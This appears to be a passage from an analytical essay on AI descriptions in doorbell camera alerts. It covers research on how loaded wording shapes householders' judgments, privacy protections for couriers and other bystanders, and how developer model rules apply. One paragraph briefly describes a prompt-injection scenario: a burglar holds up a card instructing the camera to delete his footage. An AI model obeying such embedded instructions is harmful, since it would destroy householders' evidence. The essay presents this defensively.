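| "A person stood at the door for 40 seconds" | – | – | Measured | – |
| "A courier waited at the door" | Courier | – | Long enough to expect an answer | Harmless |
| "An unfamiliar man lingered at the door" | – | Stranger | Too long | Doubtful |
| "A suspicious man checked the door" | – | – | – | Bad |

Only the first alert keeps to what the camera recorded. Calling someone a courier is an inference from a parcel or a jacket. It is often right and very useful, but it also suggests that the visitor has a good reason to be there, which would help a thief in a high-visibility vest. "Unfamiliar" may mean only that face recognition found no match, which would also happen with a neighbour of 20 years whose face nobody has saved. "Lingered" implies that the visitor stayed too long, although 40 seconds is not long to wait for someone to come downstairs. In the last alert, "suspicious"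 is a conclusion about intent, and "checked the door" could describe someone trying the handle or looking for the house number.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether an alert's wording changes how householders judge a visitor. In the closest experiment on smart home alerts, *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann, 2025), 130 people saw AI-written notifications about attacks on home devices. Notifications of intermediate complexity were the most effective, whatever the reader's technical skill. The phrasing of an alert can therefore affect how willing people are to act on it. But the experiment varied the notifications' length and complexity, not how suspicious they sounded, and overreacting to a hacked thermostat doesn't wrong anyone, while overreacting to a visitor can. The rest of the evidence comes from witnesses, police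 officers and people using search engines.

### Words that follow the event

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.5 miles per hour on average, while those who read that the cars "hit" each other estimated 34. In a second experiment, they asked students a week after watching the film whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group.

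A single verb changed how people judged and remembered something they had seen themselves. Speed is hard to estimate, so the students may have used the verb as a hint. A householder guessing why a stranger came to the door has no more evidence than they did, but the experiment did not test how people judge motives.

Wording also affects blame. People who read that a woman "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth hold her more responsible than people who read that "the candle toppled". In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it. Those who described the person as actively causing the damage were more likely to want that person to pay more. This is weaker evidence that wording affects blame, because participants who already blamed the person may have chosen words to match.

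In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a suspected robbery in a convenience store. A person in a helmet enters, people collapse, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls across the floor, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot. The other 15 used a version that followed guidance for questioning eyewitnesses, so it might ask what colour a vehicle was but not whether it was red.

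When the participants answered 50 factual questions an hour later, both groups scored about 24. But the people who had used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly, giving him an average of 8.15 on a scale from 3 (least favourable) to 21 (most favourable), compared with 10.00 in the other group. Among people who had used the ordinary chatbot, those who felt they understood the event clearly were also harsher, although their confidence did not reliably predict how much they remembered. If these results hold up, a householder could remember a visit correctly and still think worse of the visitor because of how an AI helped describe it.

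They may not hold up, because the groups were tiny and differed on only one of the four kinds of opinion that the researchers measured. If the two chatbots really had the same effect, and the four measures were independent, the chance of at least one apparently significant difference would be

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19, or about one in five.

The study also had no group without AI, so the ordinary chatbot may have made people harsher, or the careful questions may have made them fairer. The participants worked on the wording with the chatbot, whereas a householder usually just reads an alert. Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues (2024), in which witnesses interviewed by a generative chatbot reported more false memories than a group without a chatbot. Some of the errors persisted.

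### Words that come first

An alert usually reaches the householder before the video does. Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* tested how information received beforehand affects decisions to shoot. In a firearms simulator, 306 serving police officers faced a man who might be armed, after a dispatcher gave them randomly assigned information. Inlander's *Study* reports that when the man pulled out a phone, 62% of officers shot him if they had heard that he might have a gun, compared with 6% if they had heard that he appeared to be holding a phone.

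This large difference came from a false report about an object, so it is better evidence about a model that falsely reports a gun than about one that writes "lingered". The officers also had to decide quickly in apparent danger. A householder reading an alert at work has time to think, but one alone at home at night is closer to the officers' position.

AI summaries in search results had a much smaller effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, randomly assigned 2,004 people to mock pages of search results on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions were normally distributed, about 60% of a summary's readers would be closer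 to its position than the average person who had not read one.

The harm-framed summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, whereas the benefit-framed ones had no clear effect on either. The direct comparison between the two was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that alarming text is more powerful. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, and a phone notification is also very prominent. People who trusted AI more were more likely to change their intentions after reading about harms, and someone who pays for AI descriptions probably trusts them more than average.

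Xu and colleagues changed which side of an argument people read, not just the tone, so a single loaded word in an alert might have less effect. But their participants could also see ordinary search results next to the summary, while many householders will read only the alert.

Even a small average effect could make rare, serious reactions much more common. Suppose 2% of householders would call the police about a courier's visit after a plain alert, and a loaded alert makes the courier seem more threatening by a quarter of a standard deviation. If perceived threat follows a normal distribution and the threshold for calling stays the same, the share who call rises to about 3.6%. The courier would be nearly twice as likely to have the police called, even though the average householder would hardly notice the difference.

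### Judging suspicion on camera

Untrained people disagree about what looks suspicious, which leaves room for an alert to influence them. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, asked 33 students and 11 professional camera operators to watch real street footage from Manchester and push a joystick forward when events looked more suspicious. The two groups gave similar ratings on average, but the students differed more from one another at any given moment.

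Training may explain this, though the students were also younger and mostly women, while most of the operators were men. Neither group saw a written description, so the study cannot show that one would have made the students' ratings more alike. It does suggest that householders, who have no such training, will often lack a firm standard of their own for judging whether an alert is right to call a visitor "suspicious".

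Anxiety also affects how people interpret what they see. In *Acutely induced anxiety increases negative interpretations of events*, volunteers watched surveillance footage while breathing either ordinary air or air with 7.5% carbon dioxide, which makes people anxious. The anxious viewers interpreted events more negatively. An alarming alert could have a similar effect by making the householder anxious before they open the clip, although a phone message probably causes much less anxiety than the gas.

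### Why the effect may be smaller

People do not automatically accept an AI's accusations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, which participants believed was either 89% or 54% accurate. When the AI called a statement a lie, people's own ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, their ratings shifted only about five points the other way. Their ratings differed more from its accusations when it was more confident.

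The scale probably explains part of the effect of confidence, because someone who always answers near the middle will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the scale does not explain why people resisted accusations more than reassurance. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume others are honest and know that a false accusation has bad social consequences. If householders reason the same way, the alert "A suspicious man checked the door" may lead some of them to defend the visitor.

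But the AI's verdicts clearly influenced the participants. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 with the accurate detector and 0.57 with the poor one. The accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself, which is why the paper calls their rejections incorrect. Participants could also read the whole statement and see that the AI was giving a verdict. A householder may have only the alert, and "lingered" looks like a description of what happened. The third wording could be more harmful than the fourth because readers have less reason to notice the judgment and resist it.

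According to Loconte and colleagues, von Schenk and colleagues (2024) found that people who chose to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them automatically. Householders who switch on AI descriptions have made a similar choice, which may also affect how they respond to alerts.

In another survey experiment, Sola and Kubrin (2023), in *Making the call*, gave 2,038 Americans written accounts of ambiguous situations and described the people in them as Black or white. On average, the stated race did not change how threatened the participants felt or how much they wanted to call the police, although the effect depended on their political views. This suggests that not every charged word affects how readers react. The average can also be a poor guide for a courier, because individual householders may react differently.

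A householder who gets an alert about a gun will probably dismiss it after watching the clip and seeing a courier holding a scanner. The clip is less useful for correcting an alert that says a visitor "lingered", because it does show a person standing at the door, and the householder still has to interpret what that means. In experiments on blame, the wording of a description affected people's judgments even when they could watch the event on video. Incriminating background information can also lead people to misinterpret an innocent but unclear audio recording, and doorbell footage at night is often unclear too.

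### How people caption strangers

Householders who watch the clip may also describe the visitor more harshly than the model did. Posts on Ring's Neighbors app give some idea of how, because each combines a short clip with the user's own title and description. In *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022) analysed public posts from across the United States, with Los Angeles as a case study. They concluded from the topics of the posts and a survey experiment that users "actively frame video subjects as criminal and suspicious".

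*Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local?* (Vo, 2022) reports that suspicious behaviour was the second most common subject in the Los Angeles data, after package theft. In a sample of posts from Brookhaven, Georgia, that Calacci gave Vo, 54% raised concerns about suspicious behaviour. One Brookhaven resident wrote that a "suspicious character" had come to the house. Seventeen minutes later, the resident posted again under the title "Suspicious uninvited person at door" and admitted to having "No idea if he is there to sell something or to rob us." The resident's description did not support the judgment in the title.

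Other captions leave out the uncertainty or turn it into an accusation. Miami New Times found a video captioned "Unfamiliar Man. Wanted?" that showed a Black man ringing a doorbell. The person who posted it wondered whether he was a sexual assault suspect but said his face was hard to see. In The Markup's *The Downside to Surveilling Your Neighbors* (2021), a post about a man crossing a lawn is captioned only "Trespassing."

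The app's design encouraged some of this. VICE's *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* reported that in 2019 users had to label every post as Crime, Safety, Suspicious, Stranger or Lost Pet. Anyone asking neighbours about an unexpected caller therefore had few neutral choices. Ring has since restricted what people can post, and it warns in its guidelines that "Misunderstandings and rash judgments can harm people's lives".

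Loaded captions can reach police and neighbours, who may act on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Cameras, cops and paranoia* (2023) found that more than 30% of a sample of Neighbors posts sent to the city's police described no crime. When someone in Mobile, Alabama, posted a video on the neighbourhood app Nextdoor of a man taking a leaf blower, another resident proposed a sting and promised to have an AK-47 ready. That video did appear to show a theft, but neighbours could react the same way to a video of a gardener carrying a leaf blower.

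The posts show that AI is not replacing a neutral human observer. "A person stood at the door for 40 seconds" would have been a fairer title than the one the Brookhaven resident wrote, and an alert containing the word "suspicious" would have given that resident a ready-made caption. But posts about worries are not typical of how householders describe visitors, and they don't prove that captions make readers more afraid. CU Boulder (2026) reported a survey by Toby Hopp and Patrick Ferrucci in which people who used Nextdoor were more worried about crime, but worried people may be more likely to use it.

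### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the effect of wording directly with clips of actors at a front door. Most clips would show harmless visits, such as a courier waiting or a neighbour returning a misdelivered letter, and a few would show someone trying the handle. For each participant, the researchers would pair every clip at random with one of several alerts or with only "Person seen". Half the participants would read each alert and then watch the clip, while the others would read only the alerts. Everyone would rate how threatening the visitor seemed and how likely they would be to confront the visitor or call the police. Sola and Kubrin's questions about threat and calling the police would be a good starting point.

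The four alerts about the 40-second visit differ in several ways, so the experiment should also change one word at a time. It could compare "A man stood at the door" with "A man lingered at the door", then add "unfamiliar" to each. Actors of different races could repeat the same visit in the same clothes, to show whether a loaded word increases how threatening a visitor seems more for some races than others.

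The clips of real attempts to get in are essential because they test whether a calming alert would also lead people to ignore a burglar. A wording that raised threat ratings mainly for people trying the handle would help the householder without harming the courier. Raising the ratings equally for every visitor would only make householders more fearful.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the one with the robbery video. If each person judged one clip, the experiment would need about 390 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in perceived threat. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3.6% in the share who would call the police would take about 1,700 people per wording. Asking each person to judge many clips would reduce the number of people needed.

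If an alert's wording affected only people who had not seen the clip, makers could prevent much of the harm by getting householders to watch it before they act. Otherwise, they would have to change the wording.

People may act differently at home from how they say they would in a survey. A camera maker could check by randomly varying the wording of real alerts and recording whether householders opened the clip, spoke to the visitor or shared the video. The test should use only wordings the maker believes are accurate and fair, such as "stood" and "waited", because randomly calling couriers suspicious would put them at risk in an experiment they never agreed to join.

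## What protections work for people who never open the app?

Nearly every privacy setting on a home camera is in the householder's app, so it helps a visitor only if the householder uses it. Couriers and neighbours need protections that apply to everyone in view, such as short storage periods or face recognition that starts only when a visitor asks for it. As of late 2026, camera makers offer couriers and neighbours little beyond advice to householders.

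### What visitors get now

*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 leading camera and doorbell brands. All 20 fully explained how they treat owners' data, including what the company collects and how owners can control it. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the camera might also record other people, five did so partly, and four did not. None gave those people a clear way to learn about the recording, object to it or seek redress. Liu and colleagues gave eight brands partial credit for protecting bystanders and gave the other 12 no credit.

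Google's Nest earned partial credit just for telling owners that they might need to display a notice or obtain explicit consent, although its policy described no built-in way of informing anyone. Other makers also passed the duty to the owner. Under EZVIZ's policy, owners guarantee that anyone whose information they submit has approved, but they can't truthfully guarantee this for a courier who hasn't come yet.

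He and colleagues found much the same in 49 Chinese smart home apps. None gave visitors or neighbours notice, a way to consent or a way to delete their data. Nineteen policies covered sharing with other members of the household, but the account holder usually kept control. One app had permission settings for other people, but those people could not edit them. The average policy would take a visitor about an hour to read.

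When Senator Markey asked how Ring would obtain consent from passers-by, delivery workers and guests, Amazon replied that an in-app message reminds customers to obey laws that may require consent. When he asked how people approaching a house would learn about the feature, Amazon referred him to the same answer. Google's *Familiar face detection*, a help page for Nest owners, gives similar advice. Such advice reaches visitors only if the householder reads it, understands it and raises the subject with them.

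Many householders would not tell visitors about their smart home devices. Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, surveyed 200 owners of such devices and 100 people who had none. Only 42% of the owners said they would tell visitors about the devices, and 21% would explain what data they collected. A third did not understand their own devices well enough to explain them, and 24% did not want to make guests uncomfortable. Most (87%) knew of no legal requirement to tell visitors anything. The survey covered speakers and other devices as well as cameras, so the figures for doorbells could differ.

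Deletion also depends on the householder. Amazon told Markey that people recorded by someone else's device should contact its owner. Markey (2026) objected that this forces people to make a separate request to every home they visit. For a delivery driver, that could mean "hundreds or thousands of homes", according to a press release from Markey's office quoted by The Record. The driver would first have to find out which of those homes had face recognition switched on.

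### Reducing what the camera analyses

Masking is the simplest way to keep a camera from analysing people who are not visiting. The householder marks the pavement or a neighbour's gate, and the camera blocks out that part of the picture. Ring calls these areas Privacy Zones. If the camera applies the mask before it runs any AI, it makes no faceprint or description of people behind the mask. The householder loses the view of the street, which may include their own parked car. Masking does not help a courier, who has to walk into the unmasked part, and it does not block sound. A neighbour also has to trust the householder, because only the app shows where the mask is.

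Stricter enrolment would protect people the householder knows. A Ring owner can enrol someone by naming them in a recorded video, so a person can be enrolled without finding out. A maker could instead let householders save a face only while the person stands at the camera and agrees, for instance by accepting a request on their own phone. This would take a friend perhaps a minute. The serious drawback is that a violent former partner is unlikely to agree, so a householder who wants a warning about them probably couldn't get one. A maker could exempt householders who have a court order, but it would need a way to check the order.

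Even if a camera names only people who agreed to be enrolled, it still has to scan a courier's face to check for a match. But it could delete the courier's faceprint as soon as it finds no match, instead of keeping it for 30 days as Ring does. The camera then couldn't recognise the courier on later visits. The householder would still get named alerts about friends and family, and would lose only the option of naming a visitor afterwards. This is probably the best compromise if a maker insists on scanning everyone automatically, although European regulators would still object to the scan.

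Blurring gives strangers only limited protection. To blur everyone except the enrolled faces, the camera has to scan everybody to find out who is enrolled. It could avoid this by blurring every face, which requires finding faces but not recognising them. Even then, software can recognise someone again from their body shape, clothing and movement, as *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on privacy for smart glasses, points out. Google's cameras already use some of these clues. Blurring can also fail briefly. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that saves computing power by checking for faces less often, which can leave a fast-moving face exposed between checks.

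The main drawback of blurring is that it also hides burglars. At least one smart glasses system keeps an encrypted original that can be recovered later, and a home camera could do the same for use after a crime. But if the householder holds the key, they can unblur the courier too. Requiring a second person's approval to unblur footage would protect the courier better, but it would also delay a householder who had just found a broken window.

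The maker can also limit what the vision-language model writes. "Person leaves package" is enough for the householder to know what happened. If the model adds that the person is a man with a grey beard and brown uniform, those details can be used to search for his earlier visits. Leaving out clothing, build and age therefore helps protect regular visitors from being profiled through descriptions. But it also makes the service less useful to someone waiting for a plumber, and much less useful to a blind householder deciding whether to open the door. The maker could include these details in the live alert but leave them out of the stored history.

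### Limiting what happens to the results

Short retention limits protect people who never notice the camera and require nothing from them. If a dog walker comes every weekday, a 180-day history would hold about 130 visits, while a three-day history would hold at most three. The limit has to cover faceprints and written descriptions as well as video, or the descriptions will still show the pattern. Families who are away for longer than the limit may come home to find damage after the footage has been deleted. A camera could reduce this problem by letting the householder save a particular clip before it expires.

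Owners and bystanders have fairly similar views on temporary storage. In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, 49% of owners and 60% of bystanders were willing to negotiate it. Many owners want to keep data only long enough to check for problems. One participant in a later study would have deleted a guest's data three days after the guest left, once they had made sure that nothing was broken.

Limiting searches addresses the same risk without deleting the evidence. Ring's People filter finds all videos of a saved person. A maker could restrict such searches to one day at a time, or to people who had agreed to them, and apply the same rule to searches for a uniform or a red car. The householder could still look up a missing parcel, but would find it harder to check a carer's hours or show that the same stranger had come back every night for a week. The maker might therefore allow a longer search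 when the householder reports a crime. A determined householder could write down each visit by hand, but few people would do that out of curiosity.

On-device matching and encryption protect the results of the analysis without reducing the analysis itself. Keeping faceprints in the camera's own memory, as newer Nest models do, protects visitors if someone breaks into the company's servers. But a householder who has saved the neighbour's face still gets an alert whenever the neighbour comes within range. Google's cameras in one home also share a single face library, so saving the neighbour's face once lets both the doorbell and the garden camera recognise them.

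Hiding the results can be equally misleading. A Ring owner can turn off alerts for a flatmate, which may feel like a courtesy, but the system still recognises the flatmate and saves each event in the history under their name.

People ask for these technical measures less often than they ask for information and choice. Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, asked 761 Americans to imagine owning a smart device or encountering one as a housemate, domestic worker, friend or Airbnb guest, and then to say which privacy controls bystanders should have. The most common answer was to tell people about the device and its data practices (21%), followed by ways to opt out of data collection (17%). Short storage or none came up in 9% of answers, blurring faces or changing voices in 1%, and processing data on the device in 0.7%. Participants answered in their own words, so the low figures may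 mean that few people thought of these measures rather than that few would want them. But processing data on the device does not by itself tell visitors about the camera or let them opt out.

### Why a camera cannot easily honour a refusal by face

An opt-out from face recognition is harder for a camera to carry out than it seems. Suppose a courier asks a householder not to have the doorbell recognise them, and the householder agrees.

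1. The camera needs to treat this courier differently on the next visit, so it needs a way to tell that the courier has returned.
2. If it does this by face, it has to keep the courier's faceprint on a list of people to ignore.
3. When anyone comes to the door, it has to compute their faceprint and compare it with that list.
4. If it finds the courier, it can stop and discard the result. By then it has already recognised the person who asked it not to.

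The courier's refusal has therefore created a lasting faceprint, and the camera still scans everyone else's face. Deleting the courier's faceprint would avoid keeping the list, but the camera could then no longer recognise the courier as someone to ignore. This is why a profile deleted from Ring's library can come back as a New Face.

The list would also fail at times. If bad light or a helmet prevented a match on one visit in ten (an illustrative figure), the camera would analyse a weekly courier as usual about five times a year. The refusal would work at every house on the courier's route only if the cameras shared a database of people who object to face recognition. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes a similar system, Cardea, which applies people's privacy preferences by recognising faces they have registered in advance, and so creates a central store of sensitive data.

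A list of this kind can still be reasonable inside one home. A live-in nanny might agree to let the camera keep her faceprint solely to leave her out of the history. The camera already films her every day, and she can ask her employer to show her the setting. For a courier, it is better not to use the face at all.

### Signals from a phone or badge

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built a system that lets people refuse without registering a face. They can swipe a hand across their face, wear a small light that flashes a code, or carry an ultra-wideband tag, a short-range radio whose direction and distance can be measured. The camera, a Google Pixel phone in their tests, finds the faces in the picture without identifying them. It checks which face is in the right position to have sent the signal, so one person cannot easily answer for another, and blurs that face before storing or sending the video.

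The hand gesture costs nothing and took effect in about 0.16 seconds, but it worked only within three metres. Ring's sharper cameras can recognise a face at up to four metres, so a doorbell might recognise a courier who was still too far away to refuse. A courier carrying a large parcel may also not have a free hand. The radio tag worked in any light and suited people who wanted to be discreet, but it is expensive and took about two seconds. A courier who spends eight seconds at the door would therefore be analysed for about a quarter of the visit, unless the camera checks for a signal before it starts its analysis.

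These tests used a phone rather than a doorbell, and the larger difficulty is getting companies to cooperate. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, notes that worn signals work only if every manufacturer obeys them, and that bystanders have to foresee the risk and prepare. A delivery firm could give its drivers tags, but Ring, Google and Apple would all have to respect them. A tag with its own fixed code could also be used to recognise its wearer, so the code would need to change or be the same for everyone.

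It would be easier to reverse the arrangement and have the signal come from people who want to be identified. The householder's sister could let her phone identify her at the door, and the alert could include her name without the camera scanning anyone's face. Couriers would not need any equipment or have to opt out. The sister would have to carry her phone, and anyone who stole it could be identified as her, so the signal should not unlock the door. The method also cannot warn of an unwelcome visitor, who would send no signal.

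### Signs, guest modes and switches

In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, 80% of visitors wanted to hear about smart devices from the owner, and three-quarters of that group preferred a text, email or other digital message. A host can easily mention cameras in an invitation. For couriers, whom the householder cannot message, the realistic options are a sign, a light or a sound.

In *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas*, Thakkar, He and colleagues (2022) asked 136 smart home users and 123 bystanders about four ways of giving notice. The table is based on the summary in *Informing the Design of Privacy Awareness Mechanisms in Smart Homes* (Thakkar, Huang and Yao, 2022).

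| Notice | What people liked | What people disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard in the home | Detailed information in one place | No control; bystanders felt that it violated social norms |
| App on a personal phone | Detailed information on a private device | Bystanders thought it invaded the user's privacy; users worried about security |
| Ambient light | Easy to understand and unobtrusive | Little information; a psychological burden for bystanders |
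| Spoken announcement | Effortless; bystanders avoid a confrontation | Little information; annoying and intimidating |

The spoken notice is the most interesting option for a front door. Guests don't have to ask the host about the camera, and blind visitors can hear the notice. Many blind people in earlier research wanted an audible or vibrating signal. But a driver who heard the notice at every camera on a route would soon tire of it. A short tone might be a tolerable compromise if all makers used the same one.

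A sign by the door is cheap and, unlike a light, can say that the camera recognises faces as well as recording video. It should be far enough from the camera for people to read it before the camera scans them. Amazon's Blink has sold such signs as an accessory, and Liu and colleagues suggest that makers supply stickers. A code on the sign could link to details of what the camera keeps. An overnight guest might read them, but a courier almost certainly wouldn't, and a sign gives no choice to anyone who has to come to the door.

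A guest mode could let the householder turn off indoor cameras, face recognition and descriptions for an evening with one button. He and colleagues recommend guest modes, but the two they found in Chinese apps only let people try the app without creating an account. Some smart speakers and other devices have features for guests, but Alshehri and colleagues found that guests normally had to register with the manufacturer to use them, which meant giving it more data to protect their privacy.

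Hosts may be more willing to use a guest mode than their guests expect. In the same survey, owners were most often willing to negotiate turning off all the devices, while visitors most often asked for them to be off only in some rooms. Owners were less willing to accommodate workers, and many gave their own safety as the reason. About 70% would address a family member's concerns, compared with 51% for a domestic worker.

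Visitors can see the position of a physical switch or shutter, so they don't have to trust an app. Indoors, a nanny could close the shutter in her break area, and LG's indoor camera, which tilts down when the family comes home, could also tilt down when a cleaner arrives. At the front door, a switch that stopped the recording would help burglars. The switch could instead turn off face recognition and descriptions while the video continued, so that the householder kept the evidence. The camera would have to wait a few seconds before analysing visitors to give them time to press the switch, and a courier in a hurry might not bother. A button that starts face recognition, like the one European regulators describe, would protect more people, because those who didn't press it would not be recognised.

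### Protections for each group

| Group | Most useful protection | What it leaves unsolved | Cost to the householder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Face recognition only for people who start it themselves; history deleted after a few days | The camera still films the visit | No automatic names; less time to find a clip |
| Overnight guest | A message before the visit and a guest mode indoors | The guest relies on the host to use it | Less indoor recording during the stay |
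| Live-in worker | Camera-free bedroom and break area, visible shutters elsewhere, and agreed limits on search | The employer can break the agreement, and the worker may not dare to object | Less footage if a dispute arises |
| Neighbour | A mask over the neighbour's property and no long-range sound | The neighbour cannot check the settings | A narrower view of the street |
| Child | No saved faces for visiting children, short retention, and less searching as a resident child grows up | Parents still control the camera | Less detail about who came home and when |

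## What should an assistant do when its user asks about someone else?

An assistant should usually answer a householder's questions about a visitor. But it should describe the visitor accurately, refuse to track people who have no business with the house, and leave accusations to humans. Here, what an assistant "should" do means what its maker should design it to do, whether or not software can have moral obligations.

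A householder who turns on every protection in the camera's app can still type a question that nobody at the company foresaw, and the model has to respond. Some companies that develop these models have published general rules for how the models should behave, including towards people who are not users.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude acts for three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. If a camera maker built its assistant on Claude, the maker would be the operator and the householder the user. The courier would be neither, but Anthropic still wants Claude to consider the interests of people it does not act for. For example, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards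 the other side without arguing their case.

A courier filmed by a doorbell camera is in a weaker position than the other party in a negotiation, who can at least reply. If the courier says "Please delete this" to the doorbell, Claude would not have to obey, and neither would a model that follows OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both deny authority to instructions that merely appear in the material a model is analysing. This is sensible, because a burglar could otherwise hold up a card telling the camera to delete the footage of him. But an assistant could still pass the courier's request on to the householder.

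Askell and colleagues mostly ask Claude to use judgment about privacy. They list "freedom from undue surveillance" among the values Claude should weigh, alongside people's autonomy and protection from harm. They also ask Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, whether the person affected consented, and how vulnerable that person is. These factors favour protecting a neighbour's child over satisfying a householder's curiosity. The case of a nanny is less clear, because her employer may have a good reason to ask what she did.

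Some of Anthropic's most specific protections cover only users. By default, Claude should refuse an operator's instructions to help collect users' data illegally or discriminate against them unlawfully. A nanny filmed by her employer's camera is not its user, so she has to rely on Claude's more general aim of avoiding harm to third parties. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison suits home cameras, but builders have detailed safety codes, and nobody has written one for describing strangers.

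OpenAI relies more on fixed rules. Camera makers and householders cannot override the highest-level rules, which it calls "root". One root rule forbids models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. OpenAI says that what is private depends partly on context. Its examples involve phone numbers, home addresses and credit card details, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a face or a courier's working hours. OpenAI also rules out using its models for mass surveillance, which might include a network of doorbells searching for a person, though hardly a single doorbell.

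An exception could remove much of this protection at a front door. OpenAI lets its models summarise, sort or translate sensitive material that the user has supplied, such as an alumni directory full of phone numbers. The model should assume the user had the right to share it. A householder's own video seems to qualify. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so reworking it adds little risk. This reasoning fits a directory much better than two months of doorbell clips, because the householder does not know the courier's weekly pattern until the model works it out. OpenAI restricts the exception to "limited requests", so a maker could reasonably argue that it does not cover building a movement history.

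OpenAI's root rule on fairness suits doorbell cameras better. When a model helps someone make a decision, it should apply the same standards to similar cases and ignore irrelevant details. In OpenAI's example, Maria's proof must get the same mark as Mike's identical one. A model would break this rule if, because of race, it advised calling the police about one man waiting at a door but not about another.

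These documents apply to a home camera only if its maker uses the company's models, so they don't govern Google's cameras, which run on Gemini. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the privacy rule in either update. The main additions in December were principles for teenagers who use ChatGPT, and these don't cover teenagers whom a doorbell camera records.

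Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always meet the aims these rules describe. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that safety frameworks have tended to focus on catastrophic risks, while model specifications cover a wider range of behaviour. Evidence about how well models follow the rules on ordinary bystanders may therefore be particularly limited. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as a tool for aligning a model, not a source of legal liability, so a courier could not sue Anthropic for breaking it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how AI treats them and be able to question it, which a courier who never sees the alert cannot do.

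### Three views of the assistant's job

On the law-only view, the assistant should do whatever the householder asks within the law. Householders may watch their own front doors, or ask a friend to watch for them, so it seems odd for software they have paid for to refuse. Householders also know things the camera cannot show, for example that the man on the path is a violent former partner. If some uses of cameras harm other people, legislators should ban those uses, because legislators answer to couriers as well as householders, whereas a technology company answers mainly to its customers and shareholders.

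This view works best where legislators have considered the problem, as they have for faceprints in some places. They have hardly begun to consider written descriptions. An assistant that followed only the law would also refuse to match a courier's face in Britain but do it freely in much of the United States, although the courier's interests are the same in both countries.

On the no-wrongs view, the assistant works for the householder but must not wrong anyone else on the householder's behalf. It need not be neutral or look after the courier's interests, but it should not lie about the courier, help someone stalk them, or spread a baseless accusation, even where the law allows it. People already expect this of human employees, who cannot excuse cheating a customer by saying their boss told them to. The householder still makes the ordinary decisions, and the assistant refuses only when someone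 else would have a serious complaint.

The difficulty is that some harms build up from requests that wrong nobody, such as asking each day when the dog walker came.

On the direct-duties view, the assistant owes bystanders accuracy, restraint and fair description, even if the householder does not care and no harm is foreseeable. The best argument for this is that the assistant, like a journalist, writes about people. Readers expect a journalist to be accurate about an article's subject as well as useful to subscribers, and subscribers cannot waive the subject's right not to be libelled. A courier on camera arguably needs this protection more, because the courier cannot read the assistant's description or reply to it.

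The no-wrongs and direct-duties views differ over an error in the camera's history that nobody reads. Suppose an entry says that a courier kicked a parcel, when they only nudged it away from the door. If the householder never opens the entry, the courier may suffer no harm. On the direct-duties view, the maker would still have a reason to prevent or correct the error. The main drawback of the direct-duties view is divided loyalty, since a person alone in the house at night wants an assistant that is entirely on their side.

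### What lawyers, guards and doormen may do

Lawyers owe their clients strong loyalty, but they also have duties to people they do not represent. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to lie to other people about important facts, or to use tactics whose only real purpose is to embarrass or burden someone. A lawyer's one-sidedness is also easier to justify, because the other party usually has a lawyer too and a judge hears both. When a householder reads an alert about a courier, nobody speaks for the courier, so an assistant has less excuse for a one-sided account.

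A security guard's job is closer to a camera's. A good guard watches strangers, tells the client what happened and calls the police about a break-in. Nobody thinks the guard wrongs strangers by watching them. But a guard who reported everyone who paused at the gate as suspicious would be bad at the job, and one who logged when the neighbour's son came home would alarm most clients. A guard can also ask visitors whether they need help, and often learns within seconds why they are there. A model that has only a clip can't ask, so it should be more cautious than a guard about guessing someone's intentions.

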